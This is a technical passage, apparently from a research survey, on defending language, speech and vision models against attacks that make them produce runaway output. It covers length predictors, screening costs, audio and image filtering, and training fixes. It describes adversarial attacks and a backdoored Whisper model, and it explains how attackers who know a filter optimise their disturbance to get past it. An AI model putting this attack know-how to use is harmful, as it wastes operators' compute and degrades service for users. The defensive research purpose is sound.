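Operators already have a reason to predict output length, because knowing which requests will be short helps them schedule work. The survey *Taming the Titans* (2025) distinguishes predictors that estimate an exact token count, a range, or only how requests rank by output length. The predictor in *ELIS* (2025) passes the prompt through an existing text encoder and then eight additional layers trained on real conversations. Other predictors use the target model's internal state after it has read the prompt.

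The same prompt can lead to answers of very different lengths, which *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) gives as a reason not to rely on the prompt alone to predict length. For *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026), Shi, Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 prompts 200 times. For most prompts, the lengths roughly followed a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of σ, even a perfect predictor is off by σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, on average. Across the 300 prompts, this minimum error was 129.5 tokens, and their best predictor had an error of 168.1. Answers averaged about 900 tokens.

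An error of 168 tokens would hardly matter when looking for attacks that produce 13,000. But predictions get much worse where answers are long:

- On a set of programming problems, the best prompt-based predictor in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) was off by about 4,700 tokens on average.
- *ReasoningBomb* includes a predictor that could tell which of two prompts would lead to longer reasoning 71 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. This test left out every output that reached the cap of 16,384 tokens, and those are the ones a filter most needs to predict.
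- One prompt in the experiment by Shi and colleagues occasionally produced a runaway answer that, in their words, "no prefill-side predictor can anticipate".

A length predictor would be more useful for setting a separate token cap for each request than as a filter on its own, because even a perfect predictor would flag the AIME problems too. If the predicted length is 900 tokens and the operator allows three times as many, an attack that would have produced 13,000 tokens stops at 2,700. The cap works best when the predictor underestimates the attack's output, because a correct prediction of 13,000 tokens would raise the cap to 39,000. It also depends on ordinary answers rarely exceeding three times their predicted length. That should hold if lengths are normally distributed, but *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats them as heavy-tailed, which would make very long legitimate answers more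 common.

Predictors can also update their length estimates while the model is generating output. *OUTLETS* (2026) describes how this lets a server react when an answer runs longer than expected, though by then the compute-heavy phase has begun.

### Rewriting the prompt

A filter can also change a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it, which does less harm when the suspicion is wrong. In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the prompt. In retokenising, the text stays the same but the system splits it into different tokens, for example "stud" and "ying" instead of "study" and "ing". Both could disrupt gibberish that works only as an exact sequence of tokens. Neither should do much against a fluent attack, such as a request for an enormous report, because both preserve the prompt's meaning.

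There is little direct evidence for either method. Retokenising seems to be untested against efficiency attacks. Paraphrasing barely affected the attack in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, whose success rate went from 94.7 to 97.1 percent in one setting and from 91.9 to 90.2 percent in another. But that attack blocks service by causing refusals, so the result may not carry over to attacks that cause long output. *OverThink* (2025) paraphrases the documents a model retrieves and also filters them to keep only the passages relevant to the user's question. This kind of filter can't clean up the question itself, because the question determines what is relevant.

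Paraphrasing can also take as much computation as the attack it is meant to prevent. AutoDoS prompts average 5,215 tokens, so a paraphrase of similar length has about as many tokens as the 5,477 the attack produced on Qwen3-32B.

Adding an instruction to reason briefly takes fewer resources. *Chatter Attack* (2026) tested two such methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Without a defence, its attack raised the average output on school arithmetic problems from 424 tokens to 13,346. The better method, CoD, reduced this to 5,088, still 12 times the normal length. Accuracy on the attacked problems also fell, from 70 to 35 percent.

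### The cost of screening every request

SHIELD's three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. SHIELD rejects an attack within 160 milliseconds if the first or second stage catches it, and Sivaroopan and colleagues expect it to become faster as its knowledge base grows and the first two stages catch more attacks. Legitimate requests would not get faster, because they have to pass all three stages, which takes about 1.76 seconds. That would add 37 percent to the 4.7 seconds that the DeepSeek model in *Chatter Attack* took to answer an ordinary arithmetic problem.

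An attack on the same model took 105.4 seconds. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were attacks of this kind and SHIELD caught them all, it would save at most 10,540 seconds of generation, but screening would take about 176,000 seconds, nearly 17 times as long. Screening would save time overall only if more than about one request in 60 were an attack. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, each attack would take only about 32 seconds, and this threshold would rise to one in 18. Delays on different machines are only a rough measure of computation, but the gap at low attack rates is large.

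When attacks are common, screening saves more time than it takes. *Chatter Attack* also simulated a server on which 10 percent of requests were attacks, and the wait for the first token of an answer at least doubled. At that rate, catching every attack would save about six times as much time as the screening takes.

SHIELD's published results don't include the number of tokens it uses. Its third stage processes the retrieved attack prompts as well as the user's prompt, so three complete AutoDoS prompts would add more than 15,000 input tokens to a single request.

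Perplexity filters take far less time because they don't generate text. The target model has to read the prompt anyway, and calculating the probabilities of the prompt's tokens adds little work. If this took 10 milliseconds, about one attack in 10,500 requests would be enough for the filter to save as much time as it uses. Its main drawback is that it rejects some legitimate requests, about 1,000 out of every 100,000 at the 1 percent threshold.

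*ReasoningBomb* reports that its length predictor takes about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 191 seconds for generating the answers. The 0.2 milliseconds probably covers only the small network that makes the prediction, since the 32-billion-parameter model it relies on would take longer than that just to read the prompt. On a server that reads the prompt anyway, the predictor would still add very little time.

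An operator could mostly hide SHIELD's delay from legitimate users by letting the model start its answer while the screening runs. The DeepSeek model generates roughly 160 to 220 tokens in the 1.76 seconds that screening takes, so an attack would waste little computation before SHIELD stopped it. The server would still have to run the full screening on every request.

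## Filtering audio and images before they reach the model

A recording contains far more detail than anyone needs to understand the words, and attacks such as SlothSpeech and MORE add their disturbance to that spare detail. An operator can filter every recording before it reaches the model, to try to remove the disturbance and keep the speech. The same idea applies to images. Because the filter changes every input instead of blocking suspected attacks, it never rejects a legitimate user, but it can reduce accuracy on every request.

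### What band-limiting removes

Digital audio is a list of measurements of a sound wave, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. A tone needs at least two measurements per cycle, one for the peak and one for the trough, so the highest frequency a recording can carry is half its sampling rate. Whisper works with audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, which carries frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Speech doesn't need all of that range. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), an early defence for speech recognisers, puts the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz.

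A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff and weakens those above it. A high-pass filter does the opposite, and a band-pass filter combines the two. Most filters act gradually around the cutoff. In the common Butterworth design, the share of a tone's amplitude that gets through a low-pass filter is

|H(f)| = 1 / √(1 + (f/c)²ⁿ)

where f is the tone's frequency, c is the cutoff and n sets the steepness. With c = 7 kHz and n = 5, a tone at 4 kHz keeps 99.8 percent of its amplitude, a tone at 7 kHz keeps 71 percent, and a tone at 8 kHz still keeps 46 percent.

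Such a filter needs about 20 arithmetic operations per measurement, or 10 million for a 30-second clip. That is less than 1 percent of the work that even the smallest Whisper model does for a short transcript.

How much a filter helps depends on which frequencies carry the disturbance's energy. MORE's disturbance is 35 decibels (dB) weaker than the speech, so its amplitude is 10^(−35/20), or about 1.8 percent, of the speech's. If 90 percent of the disturbance's energy lies above the cutoff, and the filter removes all of this while leaving the speech nearly untouched, the ratio of speech energy to disturbance energy rises tenfold, or by 10 dB. The new ratio is 45 dB, and the disturbance's amplitude is about 0.6 percent of the speech's.

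If the energy is instead spread evenly between 0 and 8 kHz, a sharp cutoff at 7 kHz removes only an eighth of it, and the ratio rises by 0.6 dB. Even a ratio of 45 dB isn't necessarily safe, because Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, dramatically degraded Whisper's transcripts with disturbances 35 to 45 dB weaker than the speech. However, they optimised those disturbances as a whole, so the part a filter leaves is probably less effective at the same strength.

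### A low-pass test on Whisper

Haque and colleagues did not test any defence against SlothSpeech, and Gao and colleagues did not test any against MORE. No later test of band-limiting against either attack was found. The closest experiment on Whisper uses an attack with the opposite aim. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second piece of audio that, when placed before any recording, makes Whisper produce the end token immediately and return an empty transcript.

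Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained their own version of this snippet on recordings of TED talks. They limited its amplitude to 0.5 percent of the maximum, a quarter of the limit that they quote from the original work. They then put Butterworth filters with n = 5 in front of tiny.en, the smallest English-only Whisper model:

| Cutoff | Empty transcripts, attacked | Word error rate, attacked | Word error rate, clean |
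|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 99.7% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.3% |

At the best cutoffs, the filter prevented nearly two-thirds of the empty transcripts. An empty transcript counts as a word error rate of 100 percent, so at 6.5 kHz the remaining transcripts must have averaged about 55 percent. That is roughly the same as for clean recordings, so the filter seems to have undone the attack completely when it prevented an empty transcript.

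The filters barely changed the results on clean recordings. But 57 percent is a very high error rate for clean speech, and this model had an error rate of 36 percent in another experiment in the same paper. When a recogniser already makes so many errors, slight damage from a filter may not show.

A filter with a 5.5 kHz cutoff removes more of every high frequency than one at 6.5 kHz, yet it left nearly twice as many transcripts empty. The published rates are consistent with a sample of 200 clips, so a gap of more than 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It could instead come from a quirk of the particular snippet used in the attack. Wong and Shen acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments only once, so the best cutoff for this snippet may not suit another attack.

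They also tried mu-law, a telephony encoding that compresses loud sounds more than quiet ones. Every attacked transcript stayed empty, whether or not they reversed the encoding afterwards. According to their equations, reversing it restores the original signal exactly unless the values are rounded in between, so the test with reversal provides little evidence about compression that discards detail.

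All of this is indirect evidence about loops. The silencing attack only has to make the end token likely at the first step, while a lengthening attack has to keep it unlikely for hundreds of steps. The snippet also comes before the speech, whereas MORE's disturbance overlaps with it. The experiment shows that a simple filter can break a finely tuned disturbance, but it didn't measure how many endless transcripts the filter would prevent.

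If MORE's attacks on Whisper-base had the same 35 percent success rate and the failed attacks had no effect, transcripts would still average about 119 tokens, 5.5 times the clean length.

### Compression against an attack that lengthens speech

Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Never Stop Speaking*. They attacked speech language models, which take a spoken question and answer in speech. Their disturbance, optimised using the model's weights, raised the average output of the 1.5-billion-parameter LFM2.5-Audio from 198 tokens to 942, and 87 percent of the attacks reached the cap of 1,024. The words of the answer stayed largely the same, with long silences between them.

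The disturbance was faint, with an amplitude of at most 0.0001 of the maximum, or about three times the smallest step that 16-bit audio can represent. MP3 compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, made the attack less effective. Adding random noise also disrupted the attack, but only when the noise was about as strong as the disturbance. Disturbances made for one model rarely worked on another, reaching the cap in 7 to 13 percent of cases, which again suggests that they depend on precise details.

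Cheng and colleagues expect resampling and filtering to interfere with the attack in a similar way, but they give no figures for either. They don't report how MP3 compression affects the model's answers to clean recordings. They warn that an attacker could account for the processing when optimising the disturbance.

### Why an informed attacker can get past a band filter

A band filter processes speech and disturbance separately, even when they arrive mixed. If x is the speech, δ the disturbance and F the filter, then

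F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

An attacker can therefore choose a δ that lies entirely within the frequencies the filter keeps. With a sharp filter, F(δ) then equals δ, so the model receives the full disturbance. A 7 kHz cutoff still leaves the attacker seven-eighths of the frequency range of audio sampled at 16 kHz. In practice, the attacker finds a suitable δ by optimising it with a copy of the filter placed in front of the model.

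Eisenhofer and colleagues tested band-pass filters on Kaldi, an open speech recogniser that was widely used at the time. Their attacker knew everything about the system and tried to make it transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. With a filter that kept 300 to 7,000 Hz, 18 out of 20 attacks succeeded. The number was the same when the upper limit was lowered to 5,000 Hz, and 11 attacks still succeeded at 3,000 Hz. The disturbance didn't have to become much louder either. On average, the speech was 7.8 dB stronger than the disturbance with the widest filter and 7.3 dB stronger with the narrowest.

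The filters did little harm to normal transcription because Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi for each one. Kaldi's word error rate was 5.9 percent without a filter, 5.55 percent with a filter that kept 200 to 7,000 Hz, and 6.4 percent with one that kept 300 to 3,000 Hz.

### Dompteur: removing what people can't hear

Band-pass filters don't remove quiet disturbances within the voice range, so Dompteur also removes sounds that a listener wouldn't notice. Some are too quiet to hear, and others are masked, meaning hidden by a louder sound at a nearby frequency or a moment earlier. MP3 compression relies on the same limits of human hearing.

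Dompteur divides the recording into short moments and many narrow frequency bands. For each combination, it estimates how loud a sound would have to be for a person to hear it, and deletes anything at or below that threshold. A margin Φ, in decibels, raises the threshold, so larger values also delete faintly audible sounds. A band-pass filter then removes everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz.

If a filter removes the inaudible parts of recordings, the recogniser has to be trained on audio filtered in the same way. Unmodified Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9 to 8.7 percent on filtered recordings, so it had been using sounds that people can't hear. After retraining on filtered audio, the rate was 6.1 percent.

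Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked the retrained system on 50 recordings, again with full knowledge of the defence. The last column shows how much stronger, on average, the speech was than the disturbance in the successful attacks. A negative value means the disturbance was stronger.

| System | Word error rate, clean | Successful attacks | Speech relative to disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
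| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

(The attack on unmodified Kaldi tried to keep its disturbance inaudible. Without that restriction, it succeeded all 50 times.)

Dompteur therefore forced attackers to make audible changes. In a listening test with 355 people, participants could clearly tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings. The attacks on Dompteur added an average of 24 dB more disturbance than those on unmodified Kaldi, but this figure is based on only the two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12. At Φ = 6, where most attacks succeeded, the increase was about 13 dB.

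Making an attack audible helps when a person might hear it, for example when someone tampers with a podcast that another person later transcribes. It does little to protect an operator whose attacker uploads recordings directly, because nobody needs to listen to them and the attacker can make the disturbance as loud as necessary. For efficiency attacks, the fall in the success rate therefore matters more than the added noise. That fall was large only at Φ = 12 and above, where the word error rate on clean speech rose by about a quarter or more.

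Even that fall may not occur with Whisper. Forcing an exact sentence is hard, while Eisenhofer and colleagues describe attacks without a specific target as fairly easy. Kaldi also finds the most likely words for a fixed series of short time frames, so it has no end token for an attacker to delay.

Retraining is another obstacle. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi on 81 hours of speech, while OpenAI trained Whisper on more than half a million hours. Eisenhofer's group suggests that adapting an existing model might avoid part of this work, but they didn't try it.

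### Noise reduction, resampling and neural compression

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) tested three more kinds of processing on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. The attack was a four-second noise that made the model write "Hey Qwen", the phrase that would wake a voice assistant. This too is indirect evidence, because the attack forced a short phrase rather than a long answer.

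They tested the noise as a digital file and as a recording, made by playing it on a laptop and capturing it with a phone. Both versions worked every time without a defence. These are the success rates with one:

| Processing | Digital file | Recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate × 0.4 or × 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
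| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The noise reduction used spectral gating, which turns down each frequency when its level falls below an estimate of the background noise. It did little against the digital file.

EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio, was the most effective filter. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16 kHz uses 256 kilobits per second, so even at 24 kilobits per second EnCodec has to reconstruct the sound from less than a tenth of the data. The reconstruction is unlikely to preserve the exact shape of a disturbance.

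Resampling 16 kHz audio to 0.6 times its original rate leaves 9.6 kHz audio, which has no frequencies above 4.8 kHz, and this band-limiting stopped the attack. Raising the rate by a factor of 1.4 also stopped it, although that removes no frequencies. One possible explanation is that the model still treated the resampled audio as 16 kHz, so it played at the wrong speed. If so, the same processing would also distort ordinary speech.

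Sadasivan and colleagues don't report how any of these methods affects ordinary speech, so their results don't show whether the methods would be practical for an operator to use. The rates also come from a single noise, with generation repeated using ten random seeds, and another noise might give different results.

### Attacks optimised through a transformation

The same experiments show how an attacker can prepare for processing. The attacker changes the audio randomly at every step of the optimisation and keeps adjusting the disturbance until it works despite the changes. Sadasivan and colleagues used this method to make their noise survive the journey from a loudspeaker to a phone. They combined three kinds of change:

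- shifting the noise in time
- adding random noise
- deleting randomly chosen frequency bands, a technique called SpecAugment

Noise never worked through the air when it was optimised without any of these changes, with time shifts alone, or with time shifts and random noise. Adding SpecAugment to the time shifts raised the success rate to 70 percent, and using all three raised it to 100 percent.

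This matters for band-limiting because SpecAugment also removes frequency bands, and a disturbance that has to work whichever bands are missing can't depend on any single one. An operator who varied the filter's cutoff at random between requests, to stop an attacker from planning for it, would therefore face an attack similar to one that already exists.

Sadasivan and colleagues did not include EnCodec or the other defences in the table when they optimised their attacks. They expect that an attacker who included them could get past them, but they didn't test this. They did find that time shifts stopped attacks optimised without them but not attacks optimised with them. Since EnCodec is a neural network, an attacker could probably optimise through most of it in the same way as through the model. That would take more computation and might require a louder disturbance, but a louder disturbance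 wouldn't stop someone who uploads their own files.

### Voice activity detection

Voice activity detection (VAD) divides a recording into short chunks, estimates how likely each one is to contain speech, and discards the unlikely ones. Many systems already use it to avoid transcribing silence. It should remove a non-speech sound placed before or after the words, perhaps including the snippet that makes Whisper transcribe nothing.

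In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) tested voice activity detection as a defence for Whisper's smallest multilingual model. They had tampered with the model's final training so that an everyday sound, such as a car horn or finger snap, made it write a command such as "shut down". For detection they used Silero VAD, a small neural network, with audio chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds. They turned the volume down before the check to make the detector less likely to mistake other sounds for speech, then restored the volume afterwards.

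VAD almost eliminated the attacks that used a finger snap or the sound of a hydraulic lift. It worked least well against a car horn after a spoken sentence, where the attack's success rate fell only from about 90 to 60 percent. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the preceding speech made the detector more likely to accept the horn, because Silero VAD takes earlier chunks of audio into account.

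The filter also sometimes removed real speech. Whisper's word error rate rose from 1 percent to about 4 percent with the recommended settings, and to as much as 9.5 percent with others. Processing took longer, but still much less time than the length of the recording.

VAD offers almost no protection against a disturbance that overlaps with speech. Cheng and colleagues used VAD to restrict their disturbance to the voiced parts of a recording so that it would be harder to notice. The attack reached the token cap 84 percent of the time both with and without that restriction, so a filter that keeps all the speech also keeps enough of the disturbance for the attack to work.

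Voice activity detection (VAD) may be more useful for setting a token cap. Suppose the operator allows ten tokens per second of speech, about twice what a fast talker needs. A 30-second clip with six seconds of speech then gets a cap of 60 tokens, instead of the 300 allowed by a cap based on the whole clip. This works even if the disturbance remains in the audio, although an attacker can raise the cap by filling the clip with speech.

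### Compressing, smoothing and resizing images

An attacker can also hide a disturbance in an image so that a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, writes far more than it should. The filters for images resemble those for sound. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, and shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels.

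Suppose a disturbance makes pixels alternately 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker, like a chessboard. Averaging over three-by-three squares cancels four of the nine changes against four others, which shrinks the disturbance from 4 levels to 4/9, or about 0.4. But a disturbance that brightens a 20-by-20-pixel patch by 4 levels is almost unchanged except at its edges. Smoothing is essentially a low-pass filter for images, and an attacker can get past it in the same way, by using coarser patterns. Averaging also blurs small print, which matters if users upload scanned documents or screenshots.

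The audio results suggest that such filters could break a disturbance if the attacker didn't expect them, but the results can't show how well any filter works against images that lengthen answers, such as those in *LingoLoop Attack*. Past image defences give little reason to expect filters to stop attackers who know about them. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that researchers had used JPEG compression only to destroy disturbances from attackers who didn't adapt, and that most defences proposed for images failed once attackers knew how they worked.

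Smoothing might even help a different kind of efficiency attack. Some hardware and software saves energy by skipping the zeros inside a neural network, and sponge examples for image classifiers work by reducing the number of zeros. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) found that flat, evenly coloured images have this effect. The first layers of a classifier detect patterns, and a flat image gives results close to zero almost everywhere. The next step often shifts these results slightly upwards, which makes most of them positive. The network sets only negative values to zero, so fewer zeros remain.

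In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, 59 percent of activations were nonzero for ordinary photographs, compared with 71 percent for nearly uniform images. Müller and Quiring didn't test smoothing, but its effect would probably be small because a slightly blurred photograph is still far from uniform. The effect would also be on the energy needed to process the image, not on the length of the answer, and many vision-language models process images with a different kind of network.

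## Training models against endless output

Training can change how readily a model repeats itself or stops. Detectors and filters add work to each request, but a retrained model usually runs at the same speed as before. The developer pays for the training once, although any damage to the model's other abilities affects every later user.

Most researchers who train models against endless output aim to reduce repetition in ordinary use. Others aim to make models resist inputs crafted to waste computation, or to repair a model after an attacker has tampered with its training. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model that rarely repeats itself when continuing a Wikipedia article may still loop on an input that an attacker has optimised to cause looping.

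### Unlikelihood training

Standard training raises the probability of each correct next token but doesn't single out wrong tokens that the model overrates. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed this objective for much of the repetition in generated text and added a penalty for such tokens. Their token-level loss at step t is

Lₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − α Σ ln(1 − p(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

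where xₜ is the correct token and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every token c that has already appeared in the text, except xₜ itself.

Suppose the text so far is "the cat saw the dog and the", and the next word should be "dog". The penalty then applies to "the", "cat", "saw" and "and", but not to "dog", because it is the correct next word. With α = 1, "cat" adds 0.11 to the loss if its probability is 0.1, and 2.3 if its probability is 0.9. Xu and colleagues object that this loss penalises repetition whether or not the text needs it. Exempting the correct word partly addresses this, but the loss still penalises other repeated words that would have fitted equally well.

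The token-level loss uses only human-written text, which seldom loops, so the sequence-level loss uses text the model generates. The model is given 50 tokens of an article and continues it for 100 tokens with greedy decoding. Each token in a repeated passage adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave it. Welleck and colleagues applied this loss in about half of the final 1,500 training updates and used an ordinary or token-level loss in the rest.

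The test used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the share of four-token sequences in its continuations that had already occurred in the same continuation. Beam search is a decoding method that develops several candidate outputs in parallel, here ten.

| Training | Repeated runs, greedy | Repeated runs, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
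| Token-level loss | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level loss | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both losses | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level loss removed most of the repetition without raising perplexity. Adding the token-level loss reduced repetition further but raised perplexity by about 4 percent. The sequence-level loss also cut the share of repeated runs in OpenAI's existing GPT-2 model from 51 to 4 percent.

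In pairwise comparisons of continuations, paid crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the standard model 82 percent of the time, but both models used beam search, which makes the standard model especially repetitive. When the standard model used top-p sampling instead, the crowdworkers preferred the new model 59 percent of the time, which could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model 83 percent of the time in that same comparison.

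These tests can't show whether the model would have stopped, because every continuation was exactly 100 tokens long. The unlikelihood loss does little to make stopping more likely. When training pushes down the score of a repeated token, it pushes up the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.90, another word 0.09 and the end token 0.01, training pushes up the other word's score nine times as much as the end token's. Unlikelihood training can therefore break a loop without ending the output, as can a penalty applied while decoding.

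It may not fully correct the model's preferences either. Zhang and colleagues cite Lin and others (2021), who argue that added penalties of this kind can leave some of the underlying skew in the probabilities.

### DITTO: making each repeat less likely

Unlikelihood training pushes the probability of a repeated token towards zero. The method that Xu and colleagues call DITTO sets a more gradual target, which directly counters the self-reinforcement they had measured. They take a sentence from the training text and copy it until it fills the model's input, which in their case held 1,536 tokens. For each token from the second copy onwards, the loss is

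L = −ln(1 − |pₙ − λ pₙ₋₁|)

where pₙ is the token's probability in the current copy and pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the copy before. Training treats pₙ₋₁ as a fixed number, so it can reduce the loss only by changing pₙ.

With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. If the model gives it 0.9 instead, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69. If the model meets every target, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and greedy decoding leaves the loop as soon as another token becomes more likely. With λ = 1, the target probability stays constant from one copy to the next, which removes the self-reinforcement but doesn't make repetition less likely.

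Half of the training updates use these artificial loops and half use ordinary text. Ordinary text contains useful repetition, such as a person's name recurring throughout an article, and Xu and colleagues expect the model to learn from the mixture to distinguish such repetition from loops. Training was more stable when they placed the sentence's original context before the copies.

The DITTO paper reports that the method greatly reduced repetition without raising perplexity. Its output was also closer to human writing, according to human judges and MAUVE, a statistical comparison of model-written and human-written text. DITTO also did well at summarising news articles, where copying from the input is often useful.

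DITTO needs less computation per update than the sequence-level unlikelihood loss. Its repeated text is known in advance, so the model can process all 1,536 tokens in parallel, whereas the unlikelihood loss requires the model to generate a continuation one token at a time.

DITTO's artificial loops are also simpler than many real ones. Each repeats one sentence exactly, so DITTO may work less well against a list whose line numbers keep changing or reasoning that returns to the same idea in new words. The copies fill the whole input, so the model is never trained on a loop followed by an end token. Both teams also measured ordinary text generation, not output from inputs designed to cause loops.

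### Removing the incentive to copy

Two later methods target the tendency to copy that causes many loops. Repetition dropout, which Li, Lan, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), randomly stops the model from attending to repeated words during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the model's reliance on repeated context. The method probably also weakens legitimate copying somewhat, since the repeated words it hides include names and technical terms.

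HAPAX, the training method in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), goes further and removes the reward for predicting repeated text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair earlier in the text. If a Java program contains "public static void" twice, the second "static" and the second "void" don't count towards the loss, though they are still part of the model's input.

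This rule excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens, or 32 percent. Şahin and colleagues trained a HAPAX model with 1 billion parameters under this rule and an otherwise identical model without it. After 5,000 training steps, they showed each model a string of random tokens followed by most of a second copy and asked for the next token. The standard model was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the HAPAX model. A third model, which skipped the same number of tokens at random, also scored 94 percent, so the drop came from which tokens HAPAX skipped.

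Copying seems to have partly returned later in training. The HAPAX model's accuracy on this test was 86 percent below the standard model's at step 5,000, but 66 percent below by the end of training at step 19,900. One of its 128 attention heads still strongly matched earlier text, compared with 12 in the standard model.

The two models also tried to infer tasks from five examples in the prompt:

| Test | Standard model | HAPAX model |
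|---|---|---|
| 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Choosing the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Finding a person's name in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |

HAPAX largely preserved the model's ability to learn a new task from examples but severely damaged its ability to copy from the prompt. The HAPAX model did worse than the standard model on 23 of the 24 copying tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. It also did worse on sentiment classification, because the correct label usually appears among the examples and the standard model can copy it.

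General prediction also got worse. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's average loss on unseen text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the standard model (a perplexity of about 43 instead of 14). The damage was concentrated in repeated text, but the HAPAX model did slightly better than the standard one on tokens that a model can't predict by copying.

That makes HAPAX a poor choice for a system that has to quote documents, edit code or extract names. Şahin and colleagues designed it to study how models learn, and their main results measure copying rather than how often ordinary output runs too long. It also has to be used from the start of training, while unlikelihood training took only 1,500 extra updates.

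A stricter version also skipped tokens that resemble earlier ones, which excluded 52 percent of the training text. It cut copying by 89 percent, but accuracy on the 34 tasks in the first row of the table fell to 10.9 percent. Preventing looser forms of repetition therefore seems to harm the model's other abilities much more.

None of these four methods addresses reasoning that is too long but varied. Zhang and colleagues describe two training methods for that problem. One adjusts a reasoning model's training reward to account for a length budget. For example, the model might earn 1 point for a correct answer and lose 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens over budget. Too strong a penalty would make the model give up on hard problems. The other method finds directions in which changing the model's weights shortens its reasoning. Like the methods that shorten reasoning during decoding, both training methods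 are mainly meant to save computation on ordinary questions.

### Adversarial training as a minimum and a maximum

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For small disturbances, the usual formulation is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is the correct output, δ is a disturbance no larger than ε, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum finds the disturbance that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to minimize that damage. The two steps alternate because each change to the weights can create new weak points.

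The ordinary loss for a speech recogniser measures whether the model predicts each correct word and then the end token. That isn't sufficient for endless output. During this kind of training, the model always receives the correct words so far, so it never learns what to do after it has missed the proper end. A suitable loss could have three parts:

L = A + aB + bC

- A is the ordinary loss on the correct transcript, including its end token.
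- B is the average of −ln p(end token) over all steps after the point where the output should have stopped.
- C is the average of −ln(1 − p) over tokens that repeat an earlier passage, as in sequence-level unlikelihood training.

The weights a and b set the balance between the two parts. Suppose a clip's correct transcript has 22 tokens, the developer allows 30, and the attack produces 300. Part B then covers the last 270 steps. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 at each of these steps, B is 6.9. Training that raises the probability to 0.1 lowers B to 2.3. With sampling, the output then has a 4 percent chance of continuing for another 30 tokens. Under greedy decoding, a probability of 0.1 might not end the output, because another token could still be more likely.

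Parts B and C are useful together because B alone would let the model loop until it reached the allowed length, and C alone would let it continue with varied text. C could exempt repetition that also appears in the correct transcript.

This approach works best when the correct length is known, as in transcription and translation. It is harder to apply to a chatbot asked for a huge report, because such a request has no single correct answer and an attacker may want exactly what an honest user wants.

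### Why each training step takes so long

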